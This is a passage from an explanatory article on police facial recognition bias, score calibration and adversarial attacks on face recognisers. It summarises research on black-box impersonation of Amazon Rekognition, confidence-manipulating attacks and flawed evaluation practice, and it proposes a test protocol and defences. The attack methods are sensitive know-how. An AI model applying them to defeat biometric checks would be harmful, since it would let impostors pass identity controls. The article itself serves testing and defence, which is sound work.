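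The Home Office also bought a new algorithm, Idemia's MBSS, for a planned national system. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says that in the laboratory's tests, for every group and at every threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, MBSS found all the enrolled people and returned no strangers. This is far better than Cognitec's result, perhaps partly because the Cognitec version dates from 2020 and the company has updated it several times since. In NIST's tests, the false match rate (FMR) for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5% with one from 2024.

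The perfect score has limits. The Home Office describes the methods and data as similar to those of the earlier tests, which used mostly good photographs. There were no errors across a wide range of thresholds, which means that strangers' scores did not overlap with those of true matches on those photographs. On blurred CCTV images, that range could shrink or disappear. Police could also choose a threshold outside that range. A UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether police must use the settings without significant bias or may use others. Jones had told Parliament in March 2026 that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, and that a chief constable sets one for all forces on the NPCC's behalf.

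Later in 2026 the replacement was still on trial, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to make it available to police in 2027, and to require evidence from independent tests that police systems don't discriminate by age, sex or race. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, credits the police with taking steps against the bias but wants more done to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that police are still using the old algorithm at biased settings.

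### What poor images do to scores

A poor image can lower the scores of true matches, which calls for a lower threshold, or make different people look alike, which calls for a higher one.

When an image loses detail, its template holds less of the information that identifies the person. Suppose that, on the invented curves, this lowers the average same-person score from 0.60 to 0.40 and leaves the average score for strangers at 0.10. At a threshold of 0.50, the miss rate rises from 16% to 84% while the FMR stays at one in 32,000, so an owner might reasonably lower the threshold.

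But if two images share the same blur or awkward angle, the network may respond to that likeness rather than to the faces. If this raised strangers' average score from 0.10 to 0.25, the FMR at a threshold of 0.50 would rise to one in 160, about 200 times what it was, and lowering the threshold would raise it further. If the effects of blur and group added up, blurred pictures of strangers from group B would average 0.35 and produce a false match in one of every 15 comparisons.

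Measurements show both problems:

- **Low resolution.** The main effect on the tiny mugshots in Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment was lower scores, which is why the usual threshold found almost nobody. But no threshold separated enrolled people from absent ones well, so the true and false scores had also moved closer together. Grother's tiny face that matched a stranger shows that low resolution can raise a score too, but one example can't show how often.
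- **Blur.** Xu and colleagues warn that two very blurred faces can score high against each other. British inspectors found that blurred probes made police searches less reliable, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays the Guardian's report and gives no error rates.
- **Pose.** A turned head causes both problems, since Grother's slides show false matches rising along with misses.
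- **Ageing.** In the NIST results, the median algorithm misses more matches when the mugshots are 12 or more years apart. Time changes one person's two pictures, and there is no obvious reason for it to make strangers more alike.

Lower scores can still lead to a wrong name in a search. On the invented curves, the most similar stranger in a gallery of 1,000 people scores around 0.42. A true match that averages 0.60 will usually beat that. If ageing or lost detail reduces its average to 0.40, a stranger will come first more often than not, and a search without a threshold will return that stranger.

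Sometimes the software compares the wrong face. In some of the PND test searches, a small face in the background caused a false recognition. The laboratory marked the eyes by hand in 28 troublesome probes and, where necessary, ran the search again. Calibration cannot correct this kind of error, because the score may be sound for the background face even though the operator meant a different one.

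The quality of the stored photographs also affects the results. Computer Weekly describes a review which found that many Police Scotland custody pictures can't be searched in the PND because a software fault saved them too small and compression then damaged them further. The people in them can't be found or falsely matched. Those misses won't show up in a test whose gallery contains only good portraits.

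### Quality checks and separate thresholds

The simplest remedy is to measure an image's quality and refuse to search with it if the quality is too low. At a border gate, a refusal delays the traveller by a few seconds, because they can look at the camera again. A detective who has only one frame of CCTV must either search with a poor image or not search at all. Jones told Parliament in April 2026 that guidance for PND users covers image quality and the risk of misidentification.

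Quality checks do much less to prevent false matches between people whose faces the model scores as similar. The volunteers' photographs in the PND test would have passed most such checks, and Black women still had an FPIR of 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80. A check can also be unfair. If it rejects dark pictures and the camera underexposes dark skin, it will turn away more Black people, and these refusals won't appear in the false match figures. The owner should therefore count refusals by group. The laboratory avoided a similar omission by counting a photograph that the software couldn't process as a search that found nobody.

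Another remedy is a separate threshold for each group. In a police search, however, someone would have to judge an unknown person's race, sex and age from a poor picture, and a mistake would mean using the wrong threshold. One strict threshold for everyone avoids this problem. In the PND test, a threshold of 0.90 produced no false positives in any group, but enrolled Black men were missed at 17 times the rate of enrolled Asian men. People who care most about wrongful suspicion will prefer that threshold, though a victim whose attacker is in the database might not.

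Separate thresholds work better for image conditions, because the operator usually knows which camera took a picture. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the range of scores can change with image quality and that the threshold may need to be adjusted for the use. A police force could keep one threshold for phone photographs taken by officers and another for CCTV, and choose each using labelled images of that kind.

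### Calibrating for each condition

Instead of moving the threshold, an analyst can convert the score to a probability differently for each condition. On the invented curves, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

group A: 50 × score − 17.5

group B: 40 × score − 16

Both the slope and the constant differ, so a correction that only subtracts a fixed amount from every group B score would be right at one point on the scale and wrong elsewhere. Likewise, an analyst who adds image quality to a logistic calibration should let image quality change the slope.

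Test data quickly become too sparse when split by group and image condition. Six groups in four image conditions make 24 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the FMR is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 independent comparisons without an error, so all 24 would need 7.2 million. Pairs that reuse the same few people count for less because they aren't fully independent, and 60 women are too few to represent a population, however many photographs there are of each.

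FairCal, the 2021 method that Brown and Russell used for comparison, reduces the need for labels of race or sex. It works as follows:

1. Compute templates for a set of calibration images and sort them into clusters, so that faces which look similar to the model fall together.
2. For each cluster, take the labelled pairs in which at least one face belongs to it, and fit a curve from score to probability.
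3. For a new pair, find the cluster of each face, read the probability from both curves and average the two, giving more weight to the cluster with more calibration data.

Suppose a pair of faces scores 0.50. One face is in a cluster where that score means 95% confidence, and the other is in a cluster of equal size where it means 36%. FairCal gives the pair about 65%. If both faces were in the second cluster, it would give 36%. Clusters often follow ethnicity and sex to some extent, because the templates do, but they can also reflect differences that census categories don't record.

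Two pairs with the same cosine can now receive different probabilities, so FairCal, unlike a single rising curve, can change which pairs match as well as how confident the system is. The method still needs labels for which pairs match, and it spreads them thinly across 100 clusters. If an analyst has 6,000 labelled pairs, half of them strangers, each cluster gets at most about 60 pairs of strangers on average. Finding no false matches in 60 comparisons shows only that the false match rate is below 5%. FairCal also needs the templates, so a customer whose vendor returns only scores can't use it.

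Good average results across groups don't guarantee good results for each person, either, because calibration within a cluster is still an average over its members. A system may misjudge someone who resembles an unusually large number of people, like the volunteer in the 2022 study who matched five others, even if that person's cluster is well calibrated.

### When the images or people change

Every remedy so far relies on calibration data that resemble the pairs the system will compare. When the data don't resemble those pairs, an analyst's options depend on what has changed.

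If only the share of true matches has changed, adding the new log odds corrects the probability, as it did for the city of a million. If the mixture of images has changed, the analyst can reweight the old data. Suppose 90% of the labelled pairs are sharp and 10% are blurred, but a new site produces equal numbers of each. Counting each blurred pair five times and each sharp pair 0.56 times makes the old data match the new site's mixture. A single curve fitted to the reweighted data will be correct on average at the new site, but it may still be wrong for both kinds of image. Reweighting can't correct for blurred pairs if the old data contain none.

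A new camera or software version can change what a given score means, and then the old labels no longer apply. Little of the research on this problem has used faces. Kalita and Singh, for example, found overconfidence on noisy images in general image classifiers. Xu and colleagues did study faces, and had an encouraging result when they fitted angular scaling on one dataset and tested it on another. But both datasets consist largely of pictures of public figures, and switching to a ceiling camera in a station is a bigger change than switching between them. Brown and Russell are more cautious about how well their own method would carry over.

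The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist. Between tests, an operator can monitor the scores without labelled images. If the share of searches above the threshold doubles after a camera is replaced, more wanted people may be walking past, or strangers may be scoring higher against the watchlist. The scores alone can't distinguish the two, so someone has to identify the people in a sample of the new pictures and measure the error rates again.

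## Testing the system with adversarial images

Tests with ordinary photographs measure how often a system makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. An attacker looks for an image that causes a mistake and submits it, so an owner who expects attacks has to test for them separately.

### Kinds of attack

Impersonation and dodging change the system's decision, while other attacks change only its confidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) divides these into overconfidence attacks, which raise confidence higher than it should be, and underconfidence attacks, which lower it so far that operators start to disregard the results. In a face search, an overconfidence attack might raise a wrong candidate's score from 60% to 99%, above the level that triggers human review. An underconfidence attack might send so many correct matches to review that an office's two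 reviewers can't keep up.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, describe a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and defences, and a black-box attacker, who knows neither. A black-box attacker usually builds the image on a different model and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Some can also send images to the target and read the scores it returns. A "semi-white-box" attacker needs the target model only while training a program to make the images.

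An attacker's control over the image also depends on how it reaches the system. Someone who uploads a file controls every pixel, while someone in front of a camera has to wear a mask or glasses, hold up a picture or light their face, and the result varies with the angle and the lighting. *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020) reports that shining light on the author's own face lowered a recogniser's confidence by 28.53% on average in the tests that worked, which leaves out those in which the confidence rose. A slight movement of the head could also change the confidence without any added light, so the true effect may have been smaller.

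### Why a successful impersonation looks certain

An impersonator searches for an image with the highest possible match score against the victim's photograph. Stated confidence normally rises with the score, so this search also raises the confidence. A weak attempt may produce a low-confidence error, but a good one produces a confident error.

Calibrating the scores doesn't prevent confident errors on adversarial images. Among ordinary labelled pairs, nearly all those with very high scores show the same person, so a curve fitted to them turns very high scores into probabilities near 100%. An attacker's image paired with the victim's photograph can also score very high, but the two images show different people, and the labelled data contained no pairs of this kind.

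The effect on the evidence is easy to work out. Suppose a threshold has a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and, for simplicity, every rightful user passes. A match is then a million times as probable from the rightful user as from an ordinary stranger. Now suppose that one impostor in 100 uses an attack that works 92.8% of the time. The chance that an impostor matches becomes

0.01 × 0.928 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0093

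and the likelihood ratio of a match falls from 1,000,000 to about 108. A stricter threshold that stopped every ordinary stranger would leave it at about 108, unless it also stopped some of the attacks.

Where attacks are rare, most matches will still be right. But if an investigator has reason to think an image is an attack of this kind, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.928, or about 1.08, so the match is almost no evidence of identity.

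### An attack on Rekognition at its strictest recommended setting

The 92.8% comes from Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, who tested impersonation at the thresholds that careful operators use. Their attacker knows nothing about the target system's internals, its threshold or the enrolled person, and has no photograph of that person. The attacker can submit up to 100 image files for each victim and read the score returned for each file, and also has a separate, publicly available recognition model. With these, the attacker creates an artificial face image and submits it to impersonate the victim.

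They enrolled faces from three public datasets: LFW; CFP-FP, which pairs frontal and profile views; and AgeDB, which has pictures of people at different ages. This table gives the share of enrolled faces that they successfully impersonated on Amazon Rekognition in March 2026. The last column is the threshold that Amazon recommends for public safety.

| Dataset | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
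|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |
| CFP-FP | 99.87% | 99.84% | 95.24% |
| AgeDB | 100% | 100% | 96.87% |

An earlier attack, also limited to 100 queries, had reached 13.9% on LFW at a threshold of 90. When Kim and colleagues reran it, they got 9.27% at that threshold, and they suspect that Amazon had updated its model in the meantime. At 99 they got under 1%, so the older attack alone would have made that threshold seem nearly safe.

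Kim and colleagues also attacked three open models whose internals the attacker couldn't see. At an estimated false match rate of one in a million, the attacks succeeded against 32.6%, 84.9% and 89.3% of the enrolled faces on LFW. The success rate against the model the attacker held was 76.8%, lower than for two of those three models. The researchers attribute this to how unevenly those two models spread their templates. White-box access usually helps an attacker, but an owner can't assume that keeping a model secret makes it harder to attack than one the attacker holds.

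Some of the faces scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the victim, although the faces often looked unlike the victims. A person comparing the two pictures might therefore have spotted the fraud, but the system did not include a human check.

Kim and colleagues tested only uploaded image files. At a real gate, the attacker would have to print the face or show it on a screen, which could distort it, and many gates also check that a live person is present. They think an attacker could combine their images with existing tricks for getting past such checks, but they didn't try it. The images were only 128 by 128 pixels. With a different generator that makes 512 by 512 images, success on LFW at a threshold of 99 dropped to 53.9%. They tested one-to-one comparison, not gallery searches, and didn't attack any system in actual use.

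### Why a low false match rate doesn't limit an attacker

A false match rate (FMR) is an average over strangers who aren't trying to match. If an ordinary impostor submitted 100 random faces to a system with an FMR of one in a million, the chance of at least one match would be about 0.01%. Kim and colleagues, who had 100 queries to learn from, succeeded at least 3,000 times as often on every open model.

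Both results can hold for the same system. For each enrolled person, there may be an image that the system accepts as them, but such images may be so rare among ordinary photographs that a test on millions of strangers never includes one. The test correctly measures a tiny FMR, and the attacker still finds such an image because they don't choose images at random.

Rekognition's attack success rate can be far higher than its false match rate (FMR). In iBeta's test at a threshold of 95, at most about 1.2 in a million comparisons of different people passed. The attack passed a stricter threshold over 90% of the time. Raising the threshold from 80 to 99 should make false matches between strangers much rarer, but it cut the attack's success on LFW by only seven percentage points. An owner therefore needs to measure attack success directly instead of relying on a low FMR.

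### Attacks that change only the confidence

Attack success rates on face recognisers don't show how attacks affect calibration. Most research on that question uses general image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "dog" or "tank".

In the earlier comparison, System B made 49 errors, including 40 doubtful ones with a confidence of 0.60. Reviewers caught 80% of those 40, which left 17 errors in total. If an attacker raised the confidence of the 40 to 0.95, the system's accuracy would stay the same, but nobody would review them and all 49 errors would stand. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes this kind of attack as an attack on the decision to reject, in which the attacker keeps the predicted labels the same so that the user won't notice.

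*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gave an early demonstration of an attack that makes a classifier less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. In a black-box test on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, one network's accuracy stayed at 76.01% while its Brier score worsened from 0.336 to 0.656. In a white-box test on another network, almost all of the most confident fifth of answers were wrong.

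Systems that can decline to answer were also vulnerable. One network, trained to answer only when it was likely to be right, had an error rate of 0.12% on the pictures it accepted. Under attack, that rate rose to about 8%. Galil and El-Yaniv consider their method weaker because the attacker must know the right answers. This requirement would seldom stop an impostor at a face gate, who already knows that the two faces belong to different people.

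In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) under several such attacks. The table gives their black-box results for one type of network on two sets of pictures. The attacks left the network's accuracy unchanged, at 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 96.6% on Caltech-101.

| Attack | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: average confidence | Caltech-101: ECE | Caltech-101: average confidence |
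|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.035 | 93.6% |
| Lower all confidences | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.361 | 60.5% |
| Raise all confidences | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.028 | 99.2% |
| Lower the right ones, raise the wrong ones | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.397 | 61.8% |

On Caltech-101, the attack that raised all confidences improved the ECE, because the network had been slightly underconfident and the attack brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the ECE would have concluded that the attack had helped, even though it also raised the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

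Overconfidence can't add more to expected calibration error (ECE) than the share of answers that are wrong. If a face recogniser is wrong in 0.2% of comparisons, an attack that raised its confidence to 100% on every error without changing any decisions could add at most 0.002 to its ECE.

Lowering confidence could do much more damage. Obadinma and colleagues prove that the worst possible ECE is 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of possible answers. Face verification has two answers, so at 99% accuracy the limit is about 0.5. An attacker would reach it by raising confidence to 100% on every wrong answer and lowering it to 50% on every right one.

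Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, also study attacks that lower confidence. In their example, a classifier identifies a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. After an ordinary attack it calls the dog an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence, and after an "inverse" attack it still answers Samoyed, but with 2.3% confidence. They describe their score as positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. An ordinary attack scored 0.85. Inverse attacks on three networks scored −0.69, −0.72 and −0.24 when the attacker had the target model, but between 0.02 and 0.07 when the images were made on a different model, so underconfidence hardly transferred in that test.

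Their remedy, inverse adversarial training, adds such underconfident pictures to the training data. They report that combining it with ordinary adversarial training makes a network withstand both kinds of attack. The paper is an unfinished draft, and the two tables meant to compare the defences are empty, so the claim rests on its graphs.

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested detectors for AI-generated pictures under conditions closer to those of a working system. They altered only a strip at the top or bottom of each picture, and designed the changes to survive resizing and compression. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.167 on clean pictures to 0.237 with the top strip altered and 0.251 with the bottom strip altered.

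Those figures probably understate the change. The detector was about 97% accurate on clean pictures, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of the original 0.167, and the rest must have been underconfidence. Budhkar and colleagues found that under attack, the detector was instead overconfident in its mistakes. The paper gives two figures for the share of fake pictures that passed as real when the bottom strip was altered, 78% and 35.6%. If half the test pictures were fake, only the lower figure fits the accuracy reported beside it.

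Attacks that aim only to change a classifier's label can also make its confidence unreliable. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested classifiers that estimate their own uncertainty and found that, under such attacks, the estimates no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

### The missing evidence on faces

No published study seems to have measured how accurate a face recogniser's probabilities remain under attack. The nearest recent work is *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026), which measures the expected calibration error (ECE) of uncertainty estimates in face search. Its tests include surveillance-style images, which are poor in quality but were not altered to deceive the system.

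Rekognition gave 92.8% of the LFW impersonations a similarity score of 99 or more, so at least that share would be confident errors for any operator who acts on such scores without review. This result doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, because Amazon doesn't present the similarity score as a probability, and Kim and colleagues didn't convert it into one.

The classifier results give reason to expect that face recognition will also be badly calibrated under attack, but their numbers can't be applied to it directly. A classifier chooses among labels it was trained on, while a face recogniser compares two templates, often of people who weren't in its training data, and applies a threshold that may be very strict. An owner who wants a figure for a particular system will have to measure that system's calibration under attack.

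### A test protocol

The test needs different starting pairs for each kind of attack:

| Attacker's goal | Pairs to start from | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Different people | The score reaches the threshold |
| Dodging | Same person | The score falls below the threshold |
| Raising confidence | Pairs the system gets wrong | The decision stays wrong and skips review |
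| Lowering confidence | Pairs the system gets right | The decision stays right but goes to review |

The steps are then:

1. Fix the whole system before the test starts, including the software version, the deployed threshold, the conversion from score to probability, the confidence below which a person reviews the result, and any defences.
2. Collect clean pairs showing people who appear in neither the tuning data nor the calibration data.
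3. Write down what each attacker knows, how many queries the attacker may make, and whether the attacker uploads files or stands in front of the camera.
4. Attack the same pairs that were used for the clean test, so that the two sets of results differ only because of the attack.
5. For clean and attacked images separately, report the error rates at the deployed threshold, the ECE, and the share of all decisions that are confident errors, meaning wrong decisions with enough confidence to skip review.
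6. Repeat the attacks with someone who has full details of the defences and is trying to get round them.
7. Run the test again whenever the software, the threshold or a defence changes.

Step 5 keeps the two sets separate because pooling them would hide the attacks. If 10,000 ordinary comparisons have an ECE of 0.010 and the tester adds ten successful impersonations at 99% confidence, the pooled ECE is at most 0.011. The ECE on attacked images covers only attacks, so it doesn't predict the system's calibration in ordinary use.

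The test includes the share of confident errors because the expected calibration error (ECE) can improve during an attack, as it did on Caltech-101. Accuracy needs reporting too, since a system can be well calibrated and wrong half the time. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), which tests a model that matches pictures to text, plots the ECE against accuracy under a strong standard set of attacks, so readers can see whether a defence improves one by making the other worse.

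The number of independent faces in a test limits how precisely it can measure an error rate. *Doctor Trigger* (2026), a paper on face verification, notes that with n independent negative faces, a measured false positive rate can only move in steps of 1/n. Its smallest test has 209 such faces, so by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% even if the test found no errors. Retraining the model from a new random start or attacking the same few victims many times doesn't increase the number of independent faces.

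Step 6 is the hardest step and the easiest to skip. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that seem to work against a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows about them. A tester who uses only a public attack program learns only whether the system stops that program. If the owner can't afford to hire a skilled attacker, the report should at least state that the test didn't include one.

### Defences

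Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Kilany and Mahfouz call it the most popular defence, but say it takes longer than normal training and leaves models open to kinds of attack they weren't trained on. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack on confidence.

Obadinma and colleagues had mixed results with adversarial training. Under their most harmful attack on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE from 0.606 to 0.431, but accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.0%. It worked far better on Caltech-101, cutting the ECE from 0.397 to 0.079. They also tried three networks that ranked among the most attack-resistant on a public leaderboard. These had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.19 before any attack, and accuracies of only 62% to 69%. A border agency couldn't accept such losses in accuracy, though they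 might be smaller for a face recogniser.

Recalibrating the scores afterwards helps little. Temperature scaling, a common method that rescales all of a network's outputs by one number, left the ECE on CIFAR-100 at 0.643 after the attack, slightly worse than with no recalibration. A method Obadinma and colleagues designed to deal with the attack reduced it to 0.218 by raising low confidence scores. This works when most low scores belong to correct answers whose confidence an attacker has lowered. In a system that sends low-confidence matches to a reviewer, it could turn low-confidence errors into confident ones.

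Detectors are meant to spot attacked images before they reach the recogniser, which doesn't have to be changed. Attacks on confidence can be harder to spot than ordinary ones, perhaps because they don't have to change the recogniser's answer. In one comparison by Obadinma and colleagues, a detector was right 98% of the time about ordinary black-box attacks, but only 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing, about attacks that raised confidence. The same detector was right 90% of the time when the attacker used a white-box method to raise confidence, so a single detection rate can't summarise its performance.

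Kalita and Singh tested a simpler check, which makes small changes to a picture, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measures whether the answer stays the same. The check ranked a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a clean one 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the classifier's own confidence and 50% for guessing. An attacker who knew about the check could get past it, but succeeded much less often overall. On clean pictures, however, the check was worse than plain confidence at finding errors, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

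Any detector will also stop some honest users. If it wrongly flags 1% of them and one attempt in 10,000 is an attack, it will flag about 100 honest people for each attacker it catches. Programs that clean suspicious noise out of images have a related problem. Kilany and Mahfouz write that cleaning every image makes the system reject rightful users more often, so some designs clean only the images that a detector has flagged.

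Withholding the score from people who submit images is easier, and it blocks the kind of attack that Kim and colleagues used. A bank's app can answer yes or no without telling a customer that a selfie scored 97.3, while the bank's own reviewers still see the number. Kim and colleagues suggest this defence but doubt that it solves the underlying problem, because developers and other insiders may still see the raw scores. It also does nothing against an attacker who has a photograph of the victim and uses another model to build an image, relying on that image to fool the bank's system too.

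Limiting the number of attempts should also help. At a threshold of 99, the attack on Rekognition rarely worked with few queries, and its success rose sharply only after about 50. Few legitimate users would fail 50 times in a row, so the system's owner could lock an account long before then. The limit should count attempts against each enrolled person, since an attacker can spread queries over many accounts or devices.

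Changing the recognition model had the largest effect in the tests by Kim and colleagues. A model trained to spread its templates more evenly reduced the attack's success rate at an FMR of one in a million to 41.3%, from 84.9% and 89.3% for comparable models. Another model, whose templates are arranged less like those of public models, reduced it to 0.13%. In both tests, the attacker kept using the same public model and didn't adapt to the change. The 0.13% would be much stronger evidence if it held against an attacker who had trained a similar model, so a buyer should ask the vendor for that result.

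## How studies of attacks can mismeasure success

An attack's reported success rate depends on how the researchers ran the recognition system as well as on the attack. *Fawkes* (2020) presents a tool that makes small changes to people's photographs before they post them online, and reports 100% protection against models from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021) tested the same tool on Amazon Rekognition, which still ranked the right person first for 77.5% of the photographs of the tool's users. LowKey is a rival tool, so its makers had a reason to look for weaknesses, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

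In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thirteen methods, published between 2021 and 2026, of altering photographs to defeat face recognition. They read the released code instead of relying on the papers' descriptions, though three of the methods came without an evaluation script. They found that many researchers gave the models pictures that a working system never would, and used match thresholds that didn't suit those pictures. Their paper is a preprint, and one of the attacks they tested is their own, from a separate paper still under review.

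### Testing on the wrong picture

A working system aligns and crops a face before passing it to the network. Of the thirteen methods, only TIP-IM (2021) came with a test that did this. Seven came with code that shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, and four with code that cropped a box around the face without aligning it. The paper on the remaining method didn't document this step.

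Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the difference by putting the same altered files through both kinds of pipeline. They used 1,000 photographs and four recognition models, making each alteration with three of the models and testing it on the fourth. An alteration succeeded if the altered photograph scored below the threshold when compared with the original. The losses in this table were calculated from unrounded figures.

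| Attack | Success on whole photographs | Success on aligned faces | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a standard attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 30.5 |
| The researchers' own attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 6.9 |

The drop was larger on three newer models that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations. On those models, the average success rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9% for MI-FGSM and from 75.5% to 35.1% for the researchers' own attack.

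Cropping away part of the alteration accounts for only 4.7 points of MI-FGSM's loss and 0.4 points of the other attack's. Most of the loss came from resizing. The whole-photograph test shrinks 256 pixels to 112, while the aligned pipeline shrinks only the roughly 199 pixels around the face to 112. The aligned pipeline therefore gives the network a face 1.28 times as large and samples the alteration at different points.

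If an attack brightens every even-numbered pixel in a row and darkens every odd-numbered one, its effect after the row is shrunk depends on the resizing method. Keeping only the even pixels gives a brighter row, keeping only the odd pixels gives a darker one, and averaging neighbours cancels the changes. Real resizing is more complicated, but the MI-FGSM attack also relies on fine patterns like these. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken picture, MI-FGSM's success rate against one model fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. Their own attack, which uses broader patterns and concentrates them on the face, lost at most 3.5 points on any model.

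Testing on whole photographs can also make a good attack look weak. TIP-IM alters faces that are already aligned, and its success rate rose from 17.8% on whole photographs to 42.9% on aligned faces. It ranked last of four attacks on whole photographs, 42 percentage points behind the next, and third on aligned faces, ahead of MI-FGSM. The comparison wasn't quite even, because TIP-IM made smaller changes to each pixel but took more steps to find them.

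The table makes the size of MI-FGSM's drop in success look more certain than it is. The attack lost 56% of its success in the main test, but only 36% when the researchers regenerated it and prepared the pictures correctly for each model used to make it. A system's owner also can't rely on alignment as a defence, because an attack that fails on aligned faces may not keep failing. When the researchers built alignment into MI-FGSM, its success on aligned faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6%.

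### An independent test of preprocessing

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* that the processing done before recognition can make an attack fail. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people using three attacks and seven face detectors, each of which crops faces a little differently. When the recognition system used the same detector as the attacker, nearly every attack succeeded. With a different detector, success fell as low as 22%, although some changes of detector made almost no difference. They set a new threshold for each setup, at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, so reusing a threshold from another setup can't explain the drop.

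Croft and colleagues also found that the choice of resizing formula hardly mattered. This is compatible with the result from Parlayıcı and colleagues, because Croft's team changed how the program blends neighbouring pixels but kept the same region and final size. They used photographs that were already aligned and didn't test alignment. Their work therefore supports the general point that preprocessing matters, but it can't confirm how much alignment reduces an attack's success.

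The two studies' results differ on what happens when an altered picture shifts where a detector finds the face. The shift weakened two of the three attacks tested by Croft and colleagues, but added 1.8 to 4.4 points to the success of those tested by Parlayıcı and colleagues. The latter group suggests that the earlier attacks suffered because their makers had tuned them to one exact crop.

### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

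Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each recognition model, which were supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the thresholds to code from July 2021 and found the same values, to six decimal places, in seven later projects. None of the papers explains where the values came from.

They checked the thresholds on 500 unaltered photographs, which make 124,750 pairs:

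| Model | Inherited threshold | FMR on aligned faces | FMR on whole photographs | Threshold needed for 1% on whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.202 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.311 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.483 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.402 |

Whole photographs of strangers score higher against each other than aligned faces do because they share backgrounds and framing, so they need a higher threshold. The 500 photographs had no names, so the researchers had to assume that each showed a different person. They repeated the check on 500 named people and got rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned faces. For FaceNet, the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

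A threshold that is too low affects impersonation and dodging in opposite ways. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.36, but a study uses an inherited 0.30, and an altered photograph of Ann scores 0.33:

| Ann's altered photograph scores 0.33 against | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of Beth (impersonation) | Match, so the attack succeeds | No match, so it fails |
| A photograph of Ann (dodging) | Match, so the attack fails | No match, so it succeeds |

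The low threshold therefore overstates the success of impersonation and understates that of dodging. On whole photographs, correcting the threshold cut the success rates of two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM from 31.6% to 14.7%. These figures come from the researchers' own runs. DiffAM's paper reports 75.79%, and the researchers could explain only a small part of that gap. Their result shows how much the threshold matters, but it doesn't correct the published figure.

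With the right thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate was only 1.3 points lower on aligned faces than on whole photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. DiffAM did slightly better on aligned faces. So the evidence that tests on whole photographs overstate success applies to dodging, while the inflated impersonation results come from using the wrong thresholds.

Some researchers measure privacy by whether an altered photograph impersonates someone else. This can overstate privacy, because Ann's altered photograph could match Beth and still match Ann. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that few studies have examined how success at impersonation relates to success at dodging, or avoiding a match with oneself.

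### Comparing scores without a threshold

Success rates also make it hard to tell how much the choice of pipeline matters. Parlayıcı and colleagues varied the strength of a separately generated version of MI-FGSM:

| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | Success on whole photographs | Points lost on aligned faces | Average change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | −0.030 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | −0.037 |
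| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | −0.028 |

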